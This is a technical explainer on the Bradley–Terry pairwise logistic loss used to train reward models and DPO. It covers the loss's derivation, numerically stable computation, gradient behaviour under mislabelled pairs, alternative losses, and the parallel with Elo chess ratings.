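# The pairwise logistic loss for training reward models: its gradient and its behaviour under noisy labels

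## Reward models and the Bradley–Terry assumption

The pairwise logistic loss is the usual training objective for reward models, the neural networks that score a language model's answers while developers train it to behave as people want. A reward model learns from comparisons in which someone reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training adjusts the network until the picked response tends to get the higher score. The loss measures how badly the scores fit the picks. For one comparison, it is the negative logarithm of the pick's probability, which is calculated from the two scores using a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

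People often disagree about which of two responses is better, and some recorded choices are mistakes, so it matters how large the loss gradient is when a pair's label contradicts the scores. The size of the gradient with respect to the reward gap has a fixed upper limit, and it approaches zero as the scores agree more strongly with the label. This seems to limit the harm from bad labels, but how well it does so depends first on what a label means in the 1952 Bradley–Terry model.

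### What a reward model is

A reward model maps a prompt and a response to one number. Its builders usually start with a trained language model, whose last layer turns an internal vector (the hidden state) into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). They replace that layer with a much smaller one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) added a "randomly initialized linear head" that multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a single value. The vector normally comes from the last token of the response because the network has processed the whole text by then, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reward models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

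The training data consist of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled as preferred (the chosen response) and the other as rejected. Stiennon's group released 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine.

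After training, the reward model's scores replace human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Both OpenAI teams subtracted a penalty from the score, weighted by a coefficient β, to discourage the model from drifting from its starting point. Developers also use the scores more simply, by generating several responses and keeping the one that scores highest.

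Picking the best of several responses depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning with a penalty also depends on their size, since doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. A loss that leads to the correct ranking of every pair but lets the scores grow without limit would therefore be harmless for picking the best response but could cause problems in reinforcement learning.

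### The model in its two forms

Bradley and Terry gave every item i a positive strength p_i. The probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is i's share of the two strengths:

P(i preferred to j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

An item three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons in four. Neural networks produce numbers of either sign, so reward modelling uses the logarithm of the strength as the score, r_i = log p_i. Putting p_i = e^(r_i) into the fraction and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) gives the second form:

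P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(-(r_i - r_j))) = σ(r_i - r_j)

Here σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)), an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 gives 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The curve is symmetric, with σ(-z) = 1 - σ(z), so a difference of -1 gives 0.27. For a preference pair, the difference is the reward gap Δ, the score of the response labelled as preferred minus the score of the rejected one. A negative gap means that the rejected response scored higher, contrary to the label.

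A taste test illustrates both forms. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) analysed 372 judgements on four variants of one food product and estimated the variants' strengths as 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. The table compares the win rates implied by those strengths with the observed win rates.

| Comparison | Difference in log strength | Predicted win rate | Observed wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 2 over 1 | 1.57 | 83% | 112 of 140 (80%) |
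| Variant 2 over 4 | 1.29 | 78% | 47 of 58 (81%) |
| Variant 2 over 3 | 0.82 | 69% | 46 of 63 (73%) |
| Variant 3 over 1 | 0.75 | 68% | 39 of 54 (72%) |
| Variant 4 over 1 | 0.28 | 57% | 34 of 57 (60%) |
| Variant 3 over 4 | 0.47 | 62% | no comparisons |

The fit is close, and a formal test gave Bradley no reason to doubt the model. The last row is useful because it shows the model's prediction for variants 3 and 4, which nobody tasted against each other. The model can make this prediction because each variant's results against the other two determine its place on a common scale.

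Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to every score changes none of the differences between scores, so the probabilities stay the same. Because a reward model only compares responses to the same prompt, one can even add a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning by itself. Ouyang's team shifted their trained reward model so that responses written by labelers averaged 0 before they used it in reinforcement learning.

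Giving each item a single score also limits which preferences the model can represent. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the principles from which people have derived the formula, and one of the oldest is that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. Judges' preferences may not follow this rule. If a group mostly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences, and a reward model trained on the group's choices can only approximate them.

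### Disagreement is part of the model

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose reward is higher by 1 than another's still loses 27% of their comparisons. Under this model, these losses are ordinary data that arise when people with varying tastes judge two responses of similar quality. A reward model that fits them well should keep the gap near 1 instead of widening it.

In Ouyang and colleagues' project, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on summaries. If two people each independently pick the better response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 - p)². A reward gap of 1 gives p = 0.73, and therefore agreement of only 61%. Agreement of 72.6% corresponds to p = 0.84 and a gap of about 1.6, on the simplifying assumption that all pairs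 are equally hard. Even perfect scores would then mispredict 16% of the labels. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested on labelers from their training groups predicted 72.4% of preferences correctly.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a set of assumptions under which the Bradley–Terry formula is true. Every response has one fixed underlying value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the response with the larger total. The difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one. All the randomness then comes from which annotator gets the pair, so a response's 0.73 probability of being preferred is the share of annotators who would pick it.

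The logistic shape is largely a convenience. Using a normal distribution instead in the same derivation gives an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits. Both have the weakness of predicting almost no dissent when the reward gap is large. At a gap of 10, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, but people misread a question or click the wrong button far more often than that. For this reason, early work on learning rewards from human comparisons allowed for some random answers.

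The assumption of one underlying value can fail without the fitted scores showing it. In an example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, two judges compared pork roasts from hogs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first judge's estimated strengths imply a 90% chance of preferring diet 2 to diet 1, and the second judge's imply 36%. Pooling the data gives 63%, a mild preference that describes neither judge. A reward model trained on the choices of forty contractors also pools their preferences, so its scores cannot distinguish a pair on which every contractor is unsure from one on which two groups confidently disagree.

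Reward modelling also differs from the taste test in how often each item is compared. A response in a preference dataset is typically compared only once, with one other response. Sun's team contrast this with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models had been compared in more than 1.7 million pairings. One win or loss is not enough to estimate a separate strength for a response, so its score has to come from features it shares with other responses, and the network learns which features go with winning. Statisticians were making strengths depend on measured features by 1973. In the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of the features, fitting the model is logistic regression on the difference between the two items' features.

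The Bradley–Terry model approximates whatever the annotators were responding to, on the kinds of text they saw. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that the model "does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic".

### From taste tests to language models

Ernst Zermelo worked out the same model in the late 1920s to rate chess players. Bradley and Terry found it again independently while looking for ways to analyse sensory tests, where a taster can say which sample is better but has no natural unit for how much. The model entered neural-network training through web search. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, introduced RankNet, a network that scores search results. RankNet passes the difference between two scores through a sigmoid and trains on the resulting probability, as Burges (2010) explains in *From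 RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to behaviour. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and fitted a reward function to the choices. They compared its scale to the Elo ratings of chess, in which a difference in points likewise predicts who wins. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries written by language models, crediting the earlier work on ranking. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended it to instructions of every kind with InstructGPT, whose training method became the template for later chatbots.

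### Present use

The pairwise logistic loss is still the default. In the November 2026 version of the book, Lambert writes that most preference tuning of language models and other AI systems relies on Bradley–Terry models, and that the many published modifications have not produced a single best practice. Preference tuning is now a smaller part of training than it was in 2023. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and no model of human preference is needed.

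The main alternative is the generative reward model, a language model that reads the responses and writes a judgement, often with reasons. According to *CAMEL* (2026), a scalar reward model is efficient and stable but gives only a number, while a written judgement can be inspected but requires more computation for each token. Sources differ on which type performs better. Lambert says that generative models tend to score lower on reward-model benchmarks. *RRC* (2026) reports that they rank responses significantly better than scalar models trained on the same preference data, and the shared data makes this the fairer comparison. It also reports that most of this advantage disappears when generative models supply the scores for reinforcement learning. This helps to explain why both types are in use and why some systems, such as *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), combine them.

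*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that applies the same loss to the language model itself, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The score of a response is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to response y for prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually the starting model, and β is a positive constant. Much of the research on noisy preference labels uses DPO. Results about the loss as a function of the reward gap also apply to DPO, because only the source of the scores is different.

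## Deriving the loss and its softplus form

The Bradley–Terry model assigns a probability to each label. Maximum likelihood training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, and the pairwise logistic loss follows from this in a few lines.

### From probabilities to a loss

Take a dataset of N preference pairs. Pair n has the reward gap Δ_n, and the model gives its label the probability σ(Δ_n). If the labels are independent, the probability of all of them together (the likelihood) is the product:

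L = σ(Δ_1) × σ(Δ_2) × ... × σ(Δ_N)

Such products are too small to work with. For the 64,832 comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, a model that gives each label a probability of 0.64 produces a likelihood with more than 12,000 zeros after the decimal point. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. It rises whenever its argument rises, so the same weights maximise both:

log L = log σ(Δ_1) + log σ(Δ_2) + ... + log σ(Δ_N)

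Training software minimises, so the sign changes. Dividing by N makes the result comparable between batches of different sizes:

mean loss = -(1/N) × [log σ(Δ_1) + log σ(Δ_2) + ... + log σ(Δ_N)]

Each pair therefore contributes -log σ(Δ) to the loss. Lambert points out that maximising the average log-probability is a different problem from maximising the average probability. Suppose that 73% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and the model gives A a probability of q. The average log-probability of their labels, 0.73 log q + 0.27 log(1 - q), is highest at q = 0.73, which matches the annotators' split and corresponds to a gap of about 1. The average probability, 0.73q + 0.27(1 - q), is highest at q = 1, which no finite gap reaches.

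### What the derivation assumes

Multiplying the probabilities requires independent labels, but pairs taken from the same ranking are not independent. If a labeler ranks response A above B and B above C, the label "A over C" follows from the other two. With equal scores, three independent comparisons would produce these labels with probability 1/8, while a random ranking would produce them with probability 1/6. The probabilities differ because independent comparisons can also form cycles, which are impossible in a ranking.

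This dependence does not necessarily bias the scores. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by picking the best response first, then the best of the rest, and so on, each time with probability proportional to strength. Any two items in such a ranking still follow the Bradley–Terry formula (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). When rankings follow this model, the pairwise loss therefore targets the right scores, but it treats overlapping evidence as if it were separate. This made Ouyang and colleagues' reward model overfit when they shuffled all the pairs together. They then put every pair from one prompt into the same batch and averaged the losses, so that a prompt with 36 pairs did not count for more than a prompt with 6. Another solution is to train on the Plackett–Luce probability of the whole ranking, as the developers of the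 Starling models did.

The formula also assumes that each response has a single score, regardless of which response it is compared with. Nine responses to a prompt form 36 pairs, and each pair could in principle have its own preference probability. The Bradley–Terry model determines all 36 probabilities from only eight free values, since one of the nine scores can be set arbitrarily.

The model gives ties zero probability, because σ(Δ) and σ(-Δ) sum to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this first among the model's limitations. An annotator who finds two responses equally good must still pick one, or the developers must discard the pair. Models that allow ties have existed since the 1960s, and *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) uses the one Davidson published in 1970.

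### Equivalent forms

Putting the definition of the sigmoid into the loss for one pair gives

-log σ(Δ) = -log [1 / (1 + e^(-Δ))] = log(1 + e^(-Δ))

The last expression is the softplus function, log(1 + e^z), at z = -Δ. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the loss in its log-sigmoid form, while Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used the softplus form in 2021.

Softplus is a smooth version of max(0, z), so the loss, softplus(-Δ), stays close to max(0, -Δ), which is zero when the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one and otherwise equals the gap between their scores. The two functions differ most at Δ = 0, where the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. A reward model that gives every response the same score has this loss on every pair.

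Here is a batch of three pairs:

| Gap Δ | Probability of the label, σ(Δ) | Loss, log(1 + e^(-Δ)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| -0.5 | 0.378 | 0.974 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| Mean | | 0.445 |

The pair whose label contradicts the scores supplies 73% of the total. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.263, and -log(0.263)/3 is again 0.445.

The same loss is also the two-class cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classifiers. A classifier of this kind outputs a number x (the logit) and receives a label z, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its loss is

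-z log σ(x) - (1 - z) log(1 - σ(x))

Let x be the first response's score minus the second's, and let z be 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. When z = 1, the loss is -log σ(x). When z = 0, it is -log(1 - σ(x)), which equals -log σ(-x), so the order of the two responses in the data doesn't affect the loss. The documentation of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists values that agree with the batch above. A logit of 1 gives a loss of 0.3132617 with the label 1 and 1.3132617 with the label 0, a difference of exactly 1. In general, reversing the label of a pair with a positive gap Δ raises its loss by Δ, since log(1 + e^Δ) - log(1 + e^(-Δ)) = Δ.

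Cross-entropy also accepts labels between 0 and 1, so a tied pair can be labelled 0.5. The loss is then lowest at Δ = 0, and training pulls the two scores together.

Minimising cross-entropy with a sigmoid is logistic regression. If the reward model's last layer multiplies the hidden vector h by weights w and adds a constant b, then b cancels in the reward gap, which is w · (h_chosen - h_rejected). The regression therefore has no intercept, or constant term. Preference data usually list the chosen response first, so every label is "yes", and a model with an intercept could drive the loss towards zero by raising it, without learning anything about the responses. An intercept makes sense only when the data keep the order in which annotators saw the responses. It can then account for annotators' tendency to pick the first one, just as sports statisticians add a term for home advantage.

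When the full neural network is trained, its hidden vectors also change. Sun and colleagues describe this case as nonparametric logistic regression, meaning that the score can be a very flexible function of the text.

### Shifting and stretching the scores

The loss depends only on the gaps between scores for responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of that prompt's scores doesn't change it. Preference data therefore cannot be used to determine whether a good answer to one prompt should score above a good answer to another.

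This matters when developers use a reward model to filter training data, because they rank responses to many prompts together. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on prompts with four rated responses each. One model learned the rating differences within each prompt and the prompt's average rating, while another learned only the differences. Each model selected the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts. Human ratings of the first model's selection were 0.118 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, although it ordered slightly fewer within-prompt pairs correctly (75.3% against 76.1%). In a separate experiment on preference pairs, a model that learned average ratings beat one trained with the Bradley–Terry loss by 0.180 points. Separately trained networks also differ in how well they rank responses within a prompt, so the missing averages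 may not explain the whole difference.

In real reward models, however, the offsets are not random. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also took three public models trained on pairwise preferences and subtracted the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt from each score. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points. The models had evidently learned something useful about differences between prompts, although the loss did not require it. Each model uses one network to score all prompts, so what it learns from comparisons on one prompt also affects its scores on others. Developers cannot rely on the offsets being useful, and the usual benchmarks would not show when they aren't, because they only compare responses to the same prompt.

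Multiplying the scores by a constant changes the loss. Doubling them turns the gaps in the example batch into 2, -1 and 6 and raises the mean loss from 0.445 to 0.481. Halving the original scores raises it to 0.500. The best multiplier is about 1.18, which gives a mean loss of 0.443. There is a best multiplier here only because one label contradicts the scores. Without that pair, a larger multiplier would always give a lower loss.

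The scale has a meaning because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the amount of randomness in people's choices, so a gap of 1 always stands for a 73% preference. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) removes this restriction. Its model assumes normally distributed noise and learns both a score and a noise level for each response. Doubling all the scores and noise levels then leaves every preference probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the scale. To resolve this, the paper proposes adding labels on single responses that indicate how likely a response's value is to exceed each of two thresholds.

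### Computing the loss without rounding errors

Computing the loss directly, by evaluating σ(Δ) and then taking the logarithm, fails for large gaps because computers store numbers with limited precision. The sigmoid falls short of 1 by roughly e^(-Δ), while neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so above a gap of about 17 the result rounds to exactly 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural-network training, the spacing just below 1 is about 0.004, and the sigmoid rounds to 1 above a gap of about 6.2. The computed loss is then 0, because log 1 = 0, and the computed gradient is also 0, because the sigmoid's derivative contains the factor 1 - σ(Δ).

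| Gap Δ | Exact loss | Sigmoid first, 32-bit | Sigmoid first, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0486 | 0.0486 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.00034 | 0.00034 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0 | 0 |
| -100 | 100 | infinite | infinite |

With 32-bit numbers, the gradient lost to rounding at large positive gaps is too small to matter. In bfloat16, the loss of gradient is about 0.002 per pair at a gap of 6.2, compared with a maximum gradient of 1. Five hundred such pairs should together contribute about as much gradient as one badly misranked pair, but after rounding they contribute none.

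Large negative gaps are more dangerous. When Δ is below about -89, e^(-Δ) exceeds the largest number that either format can hold, so the sigmoid becomes 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. Some software hides the infinity by limiting how negative the logarithm can be. A forum post about an old version of the PyTorch library, *Difference between BCELoss and BCEWithLogitsLoss when using large values*, gives an example with ten predictions, one confidently wrong with a logit of 100. The correct mean loss was 10.83, but taking the sigmoid first gave 3.60. The difference implies that the wrong prediction contributed about 28 to the total instead of 100.

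Switching to log(1 + e^(-Δ)) does not solve the problem by itself, since e^(-Δ) still overflows. For a negative gap, the solution is to take e^(-Δ) out of the bracket:

log(1 + e^(-Δ)) = log[e^(-Δ) × (e^Δ + 1)] = -Δ + log(1 + e^Δ)

The exponent on the right is now negative. For a positive gap, the original expression already has a negative exponent. One formula covers both cases:

loss = max(0, -Δ) + log(1 + e^(-|Δ|))

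The exponential now lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot overflow. At a gap of -100, the first term is 100 and the second is practically zero. The formula also preserves the gradient at large positive gaps, because the program computes the small number e^(-|Δ|) directly instead of subtracting σ(Δ) from 1.

TensorFlow uses the same formula for cross-entropy, max(x, 0) - xz + log(1 + e^(-|x|)). Setting z = 1 and x = Δ turns the first two terms into max(Δ, 0) - Δ, which equals max(0, -Δ).

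One rounding error remains in the value of the loss. At a gap of 20, adding 1 to e^(-20) gives exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the logarithm is 0. To avoid this, numerical libraries provide log1p, which computes log(1 + u) accurately for small u without first forming the sum. PyTorch's developers switched *log_sigmoid* to log1p for this reason. TensorFlow's *log sigmoid* computes the logarithm as minus the softplus of -Δ. In one of its examples, the gap is 50 and the result is -1.9 × 10^-22, whereas taking the sigmoid first would give 0.

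Developers rarely need to write this code themselves. PyTorch's documentation recommends the combined *BCEWithLogitsLoss* over a separate sigmoid and cross-entropy because it is more numerically stable. Lambert's example code for a reward model computes the loss in one line with PyTorch's built-in log-sigmoid.

A stable loss function cannot recover a difference between scores that was lost to rounding before the subtraction. Bfloat16 numbers near 1,000 are 4 apart, so scores of 1,000.3 and 1,000 both become 1,000 and their gap disappears. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the loss algebraically, but it can erase small gaps in low precision. The effect seems minor for scores of ordinary size. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored responses with three reward models in 32-bit precision instead of bfloat16, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher.

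## How the gradient depends on the reward gap

Gradient descent changes a reward model's weights in proportion to the slope of the loss. For one preference pair, the slope with respect to the reward gap measures how strongly training pushes the two scores apart, and it depends only on the gap.

### The first and second derivatives

The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of its argument divided by the argument, so for L(Δ) = log(1 + e^(-Δ))

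dL/dΔ = -e^(-Δ) / (1 + e^(-Δ))

Multiplying top and bottom by e^Δ gives

dL/dΔ = -1 / (1 + e^Δ) = -σ(-Δ)

The slope is negative, so a larger gap always gives a lower loss. Its size, σ(-Δ), is the pair's gradient weight. This weight equals 1 - σ(Δ), the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9, the weight is 0.1.

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward model's full gradient as σ(Δ) - 1 times the gradient of the reward gap Δ with respect to the model's parameters. The update therefore depends on both the gradient weight and the gradient of the gap, which also varies from pair to pair.

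The sigmoid σ(z) has the derivative σ(z)σ(-z). Differentiating -σ(-Δ) once more gives the curvature of the loss:

d²L/dΔ² = σ(Δ)σ(-Δ)

The curvature is the product of two probabilities that add up to 1, so it is largest, at 1/4, when both are 1/2. It is also always positive, so the loss is a convex function of the gap.

The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This is at most 1/4, so the predicted probability changes by at most a quarter of any change in the gap. For example, an error of 0.4 in the gap can shift the probability by no more than 0.1. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses this limit to show that a model with accurate scores must also predict preferences accurately.

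| Gap Δ | Loss | Gradient weight σ(-Δ) | Curvature σ(Δ)σ(-Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| -6 | 6.002 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| -2 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The loss, weight and curvature are nearly equal when the gap Δ is large and positive, because each is then close to e^(-Δ). As the gap becomes large and negative, the loss keeps growing, while the weight is nearly 1 and the curvature is nearly 0.

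*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that every pair starts DPO training with a gap of 0 and a weight of 1/2, the middle of the table, because the language model is identical to its reference model at that point. A pair's weight can at most double from there, but it can shrink almost to 0.

### Two meanings of saturation

Machine-learning researchers say that a gradient saturates when it stops responding to its input. For this loss the word covers two different facts.

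When the model gives the preferred response a much higher reward, the weight approaches zero but never reaches it. Each extra unit of gap then divides the weight by about 2.7, so it falls from 0.0180 at a gap of 4 to 0.0025 at a gap of 6.

When the model is confidently wrong, the weight levels off at its maximum of 1, so the gradient stops growing. Moving the gap from -6 to -20 hardly changes the weight, although the loss rises from 6 to 20.

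In the previous section's batch of three pairs, with gaps of 1, -0.5 and 3, the weights are 0.269, 0.622 and 0.047, so the misranked pair supplies 66% of the total weight. If its gap fell to -20, it would supply 98% of the batch's loss but only 76% of the total weight.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives a formula for how the gradient changes when a label is reversed. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses of a pair changes its gap from Δ to -Δ and multiplies its gradient by -e^Δ, since σ(Δ)/σ(-Δ) = e^Δ. At a gap of 6 the factor is about 403, so one pair with its label reversed contributes as much gradient as 403 pairs at the same gap whose labels agree with the scores.

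The researchers needed this formula because their method for removing biases from reward models sometimes requires a negative weight on a training pair, which they implemented by swapping the two responses. The swap has exactly the intended effect at a gap of 0, but at a gap of 3 it produces a gradient about 20 times too large. The researchers describe their treatment of this problem as preliminary.

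### Where the gradient does vanish at both ends

The two kinds of saturation are easy to confuse. Wang (2026), in *Group Orthogonalized Policy Optimization*, gives the size of the DPO gradient as βσ(m)(1 - σ(m)), where m is the margin between the two responses, and concludes that it vanishes exponentially as the margin grows in either direction. With β = 1, so that m is the reward gap, this expression is the curvature, not the gradient. At a gap of -6 it gives 0.0025, about 1/400 of the true gradient size of 0.998. Elsewhere, Wang correctly describes nearly the same expression as the curvature. The error weakens the paper's argument for replacing the logistic loss, but not its experiments, which compared the new method with four others and did not include DPO.

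Where the curvature is low, the gradient barely changes with the reward gap, because its magnitude is already close to 0 for large positive gaps or close to 1 for large negative gaps.

The chain rule shows why the gradient survives at the negative end. The loss is the negative logarithm of a sigmoid, so its derivative has two factors:

dL/dΔ = -[1/σ(Δ)] × σ(Δ)σ(-Δ)

The size of the gradient with respect to the reward gap Δ is the product of two factors. The first, 1/σ(Δ), comes from the logarithm and grows as σ(Δ) shrinks. The second is the slope of the sigmoid, which approaches zero when Δ is large in either direction. At a gap of -6, the factors are 404 and 0.00247, and their product is 0.998.

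Without the logarithm nothing makes up for the flat sigmoid. Take the squared error on the predicted probability, a natural-looking alternative:

loss = (1 - σ(Δ))² = σ(-Δ)²

The derivative of σ(-Δ) is -σ(Δ)σ(-Δ), so the chain rule gives

derivative = 2σ(-Δ) × [-σ(Δ)σ(-Δ)] = -2σ(Δ)σ(-Δ)²

The gradient weight is 2σ(Δ)σ(-Δ)², which approaches zero as the reward gap Δ becomes large in either direction. It peaks at 8/27, or about 0.30, where the model gives the label a probability of 1/3 (a gap of -0.69). At a gap of -6 the weight is only 0.005, the same as for a pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of about 2.9, so neither pair would have much effect on training.

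This loss is known in the literature on classification as the Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^Δ)². *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) says that it has proved robust to outliers and that no preference-training method had yet used it. The paper includes it in a table of convex losses, but it isn't convex, because its weight rises with the gap until the gap reaches -0.69, and a convex loss's weight never rises as the gap increases.

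Some losses used in preference training give less weight to examples as the reward gap moves away from zero in either direction. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) describes the weight in KTO, a relative of DPO based on a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses, as bell-shaped with a peak near zero. Whether a loss should give little weight to badly misranked pairs depends on how far one trusts the labels, and losses designed for noisy preferences start from this question.

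### Other losses at the same gaps

Tang and colleagues treat preference training as classification, in which almost any loss that slopes downward at a gap of 0 pushes the gap in the right direction. Besides the logistic loss they consider the following:

- the exponential loss, e^(-Δ), known from the classification algorithm AdaBoost, with weight e^(-Δ)
- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 - Δ), which the method SLiC uses, with weight 1 below a gap of 1 and 0 above it
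- the squared-gap loss, (Δ - 1)², which the method IPO uses, with weight 2(1 - Δ)

The table gives the gradient weights of all five losses. A negative weight pushes the gap down.

| Gap Δ | Logistic | Exponential | Hinge | Squared gap | Squared error on probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -6 | 0.998 | 403 | 1 | 14 | 0.005 |
| -2 | 0.881 | 7.39 | 1 | 6 | 0.185 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.250 |
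| 2 | 0.119 | 0.135 | 0 | -2 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0 | -6 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 | -10 | 0.00001 |

A different learning rate would rescale any of these columns, so it is fairer to compare gradient sizes within each loss. With the exponential loss, the gradient for a badly misranked pair, at a gap of -6, is 403 times as large as for an undecided pair, at a gap of 0, and a single bad pair can dominate a large batch. For the squared-gap loss, this ratio is 7 and keeps growing in proportion to the misranked pair's distance from the target. It is exactly 1 for the hinge loss. For the logistic loss, it is just under 2 and stays below 2 however negative the gap becomes. For the squared error on the probability, it is 0.02.

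For correctly ranked pairs, the logistic and exponential losses are almost the same. The squared-gap loss differs because it has a target gap of 1 and penalises larger gaps. A pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 6 has a weight of -10, which is larger in magnitude than the weight of 6 for a pair misranked with a gap of -2. Xu and colleagues consider this unbounded weight a defect of IPO, and one of the two losses they propose clips the weight at both ends.

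Developers of reward models have tried several of these alternatives. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes tests of hinge and squared-margin losses, and of the focal loss, which reduces the influence of easy examples more than the logistic loss does. The choice of loss may matter less than the table suggests. In a controlled experiment and on a summarization task, Tang and colleagues found that several losses performed similarly once they had tuned the coefficient β separately for each. They attribute the differences in the best β to the losses' tails, which determine how strongly each loss keeps the language model near its starting point.

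β itself changes the shape of the weight. In DPO the reward gap is β times m, the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios, so the weight with respect to m is βσ(-βm). Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. At m = -20 the weight is 0.088 with the smaller value and 0.500 with the larger. At m = 20 the order reverses, with 0.012 for the smaller β and 0.00002 for the larger. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives the same double effect for a related loss with a target margin: a larger β sharpens the fading at positive gaps and strengthens the updates at negative ones. The limit on the weight is thus 1 only when one measures the gap in the units of the Bradley–Terry model.

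### The same gradient in chess ratings

The Elo system for rating chess players changes a rating after every game by

K × (result - expected result)

The Elo rating system changes a player's rating after each game by K(result - expected result), where K is a constant and the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the sigmoid of the rating difference, scaled so that 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. For the winner, the bracket equals the gradient weight, 1 - σ(Δ), where Δ is the winner's scaled lead over the loser. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) explains that the winner gains points in proportion to the model's probability that the winner would have lost, and the loser drops by the same amount. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) derives the rule as one step of gradient descent on the loss for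 the latest game.

Suppose that K is 20 in the Elo system and a player is rated 400 points above an opponent. The expected result is 0.909, so the favourite gains 1.8 points for a win and drops 18.2 for a loss. With a lead of 800 points, the favourite drops 19.8 for a loss. No single loss can lower the rating by more than 20 points, however large the lead, but repeated losses add up. Ten straight losses to the same opponent, starting from the 800-point lead, would lower the favourite's rating by about 194 points.

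Because every rating change has the same form, a player's total change over many games is K times the difference between actual and expected wins. If a rating has moved by 200 points over 1,000 games with K = 20, the player has won 10 games more or fewer than the ratings predicted, an error of one percentage point. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) uses this argument to show that Elo's predicted win rates become correct on average for anyone who plays often enough, even if an adversary arranges the games, provided that the ratings do not grow too fast. It also applies the Elo rule to data from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of language models. The largest step size made the predictions correct on average soonest but had the highest loss, since large steps make the ratings fluctuate more after each result.

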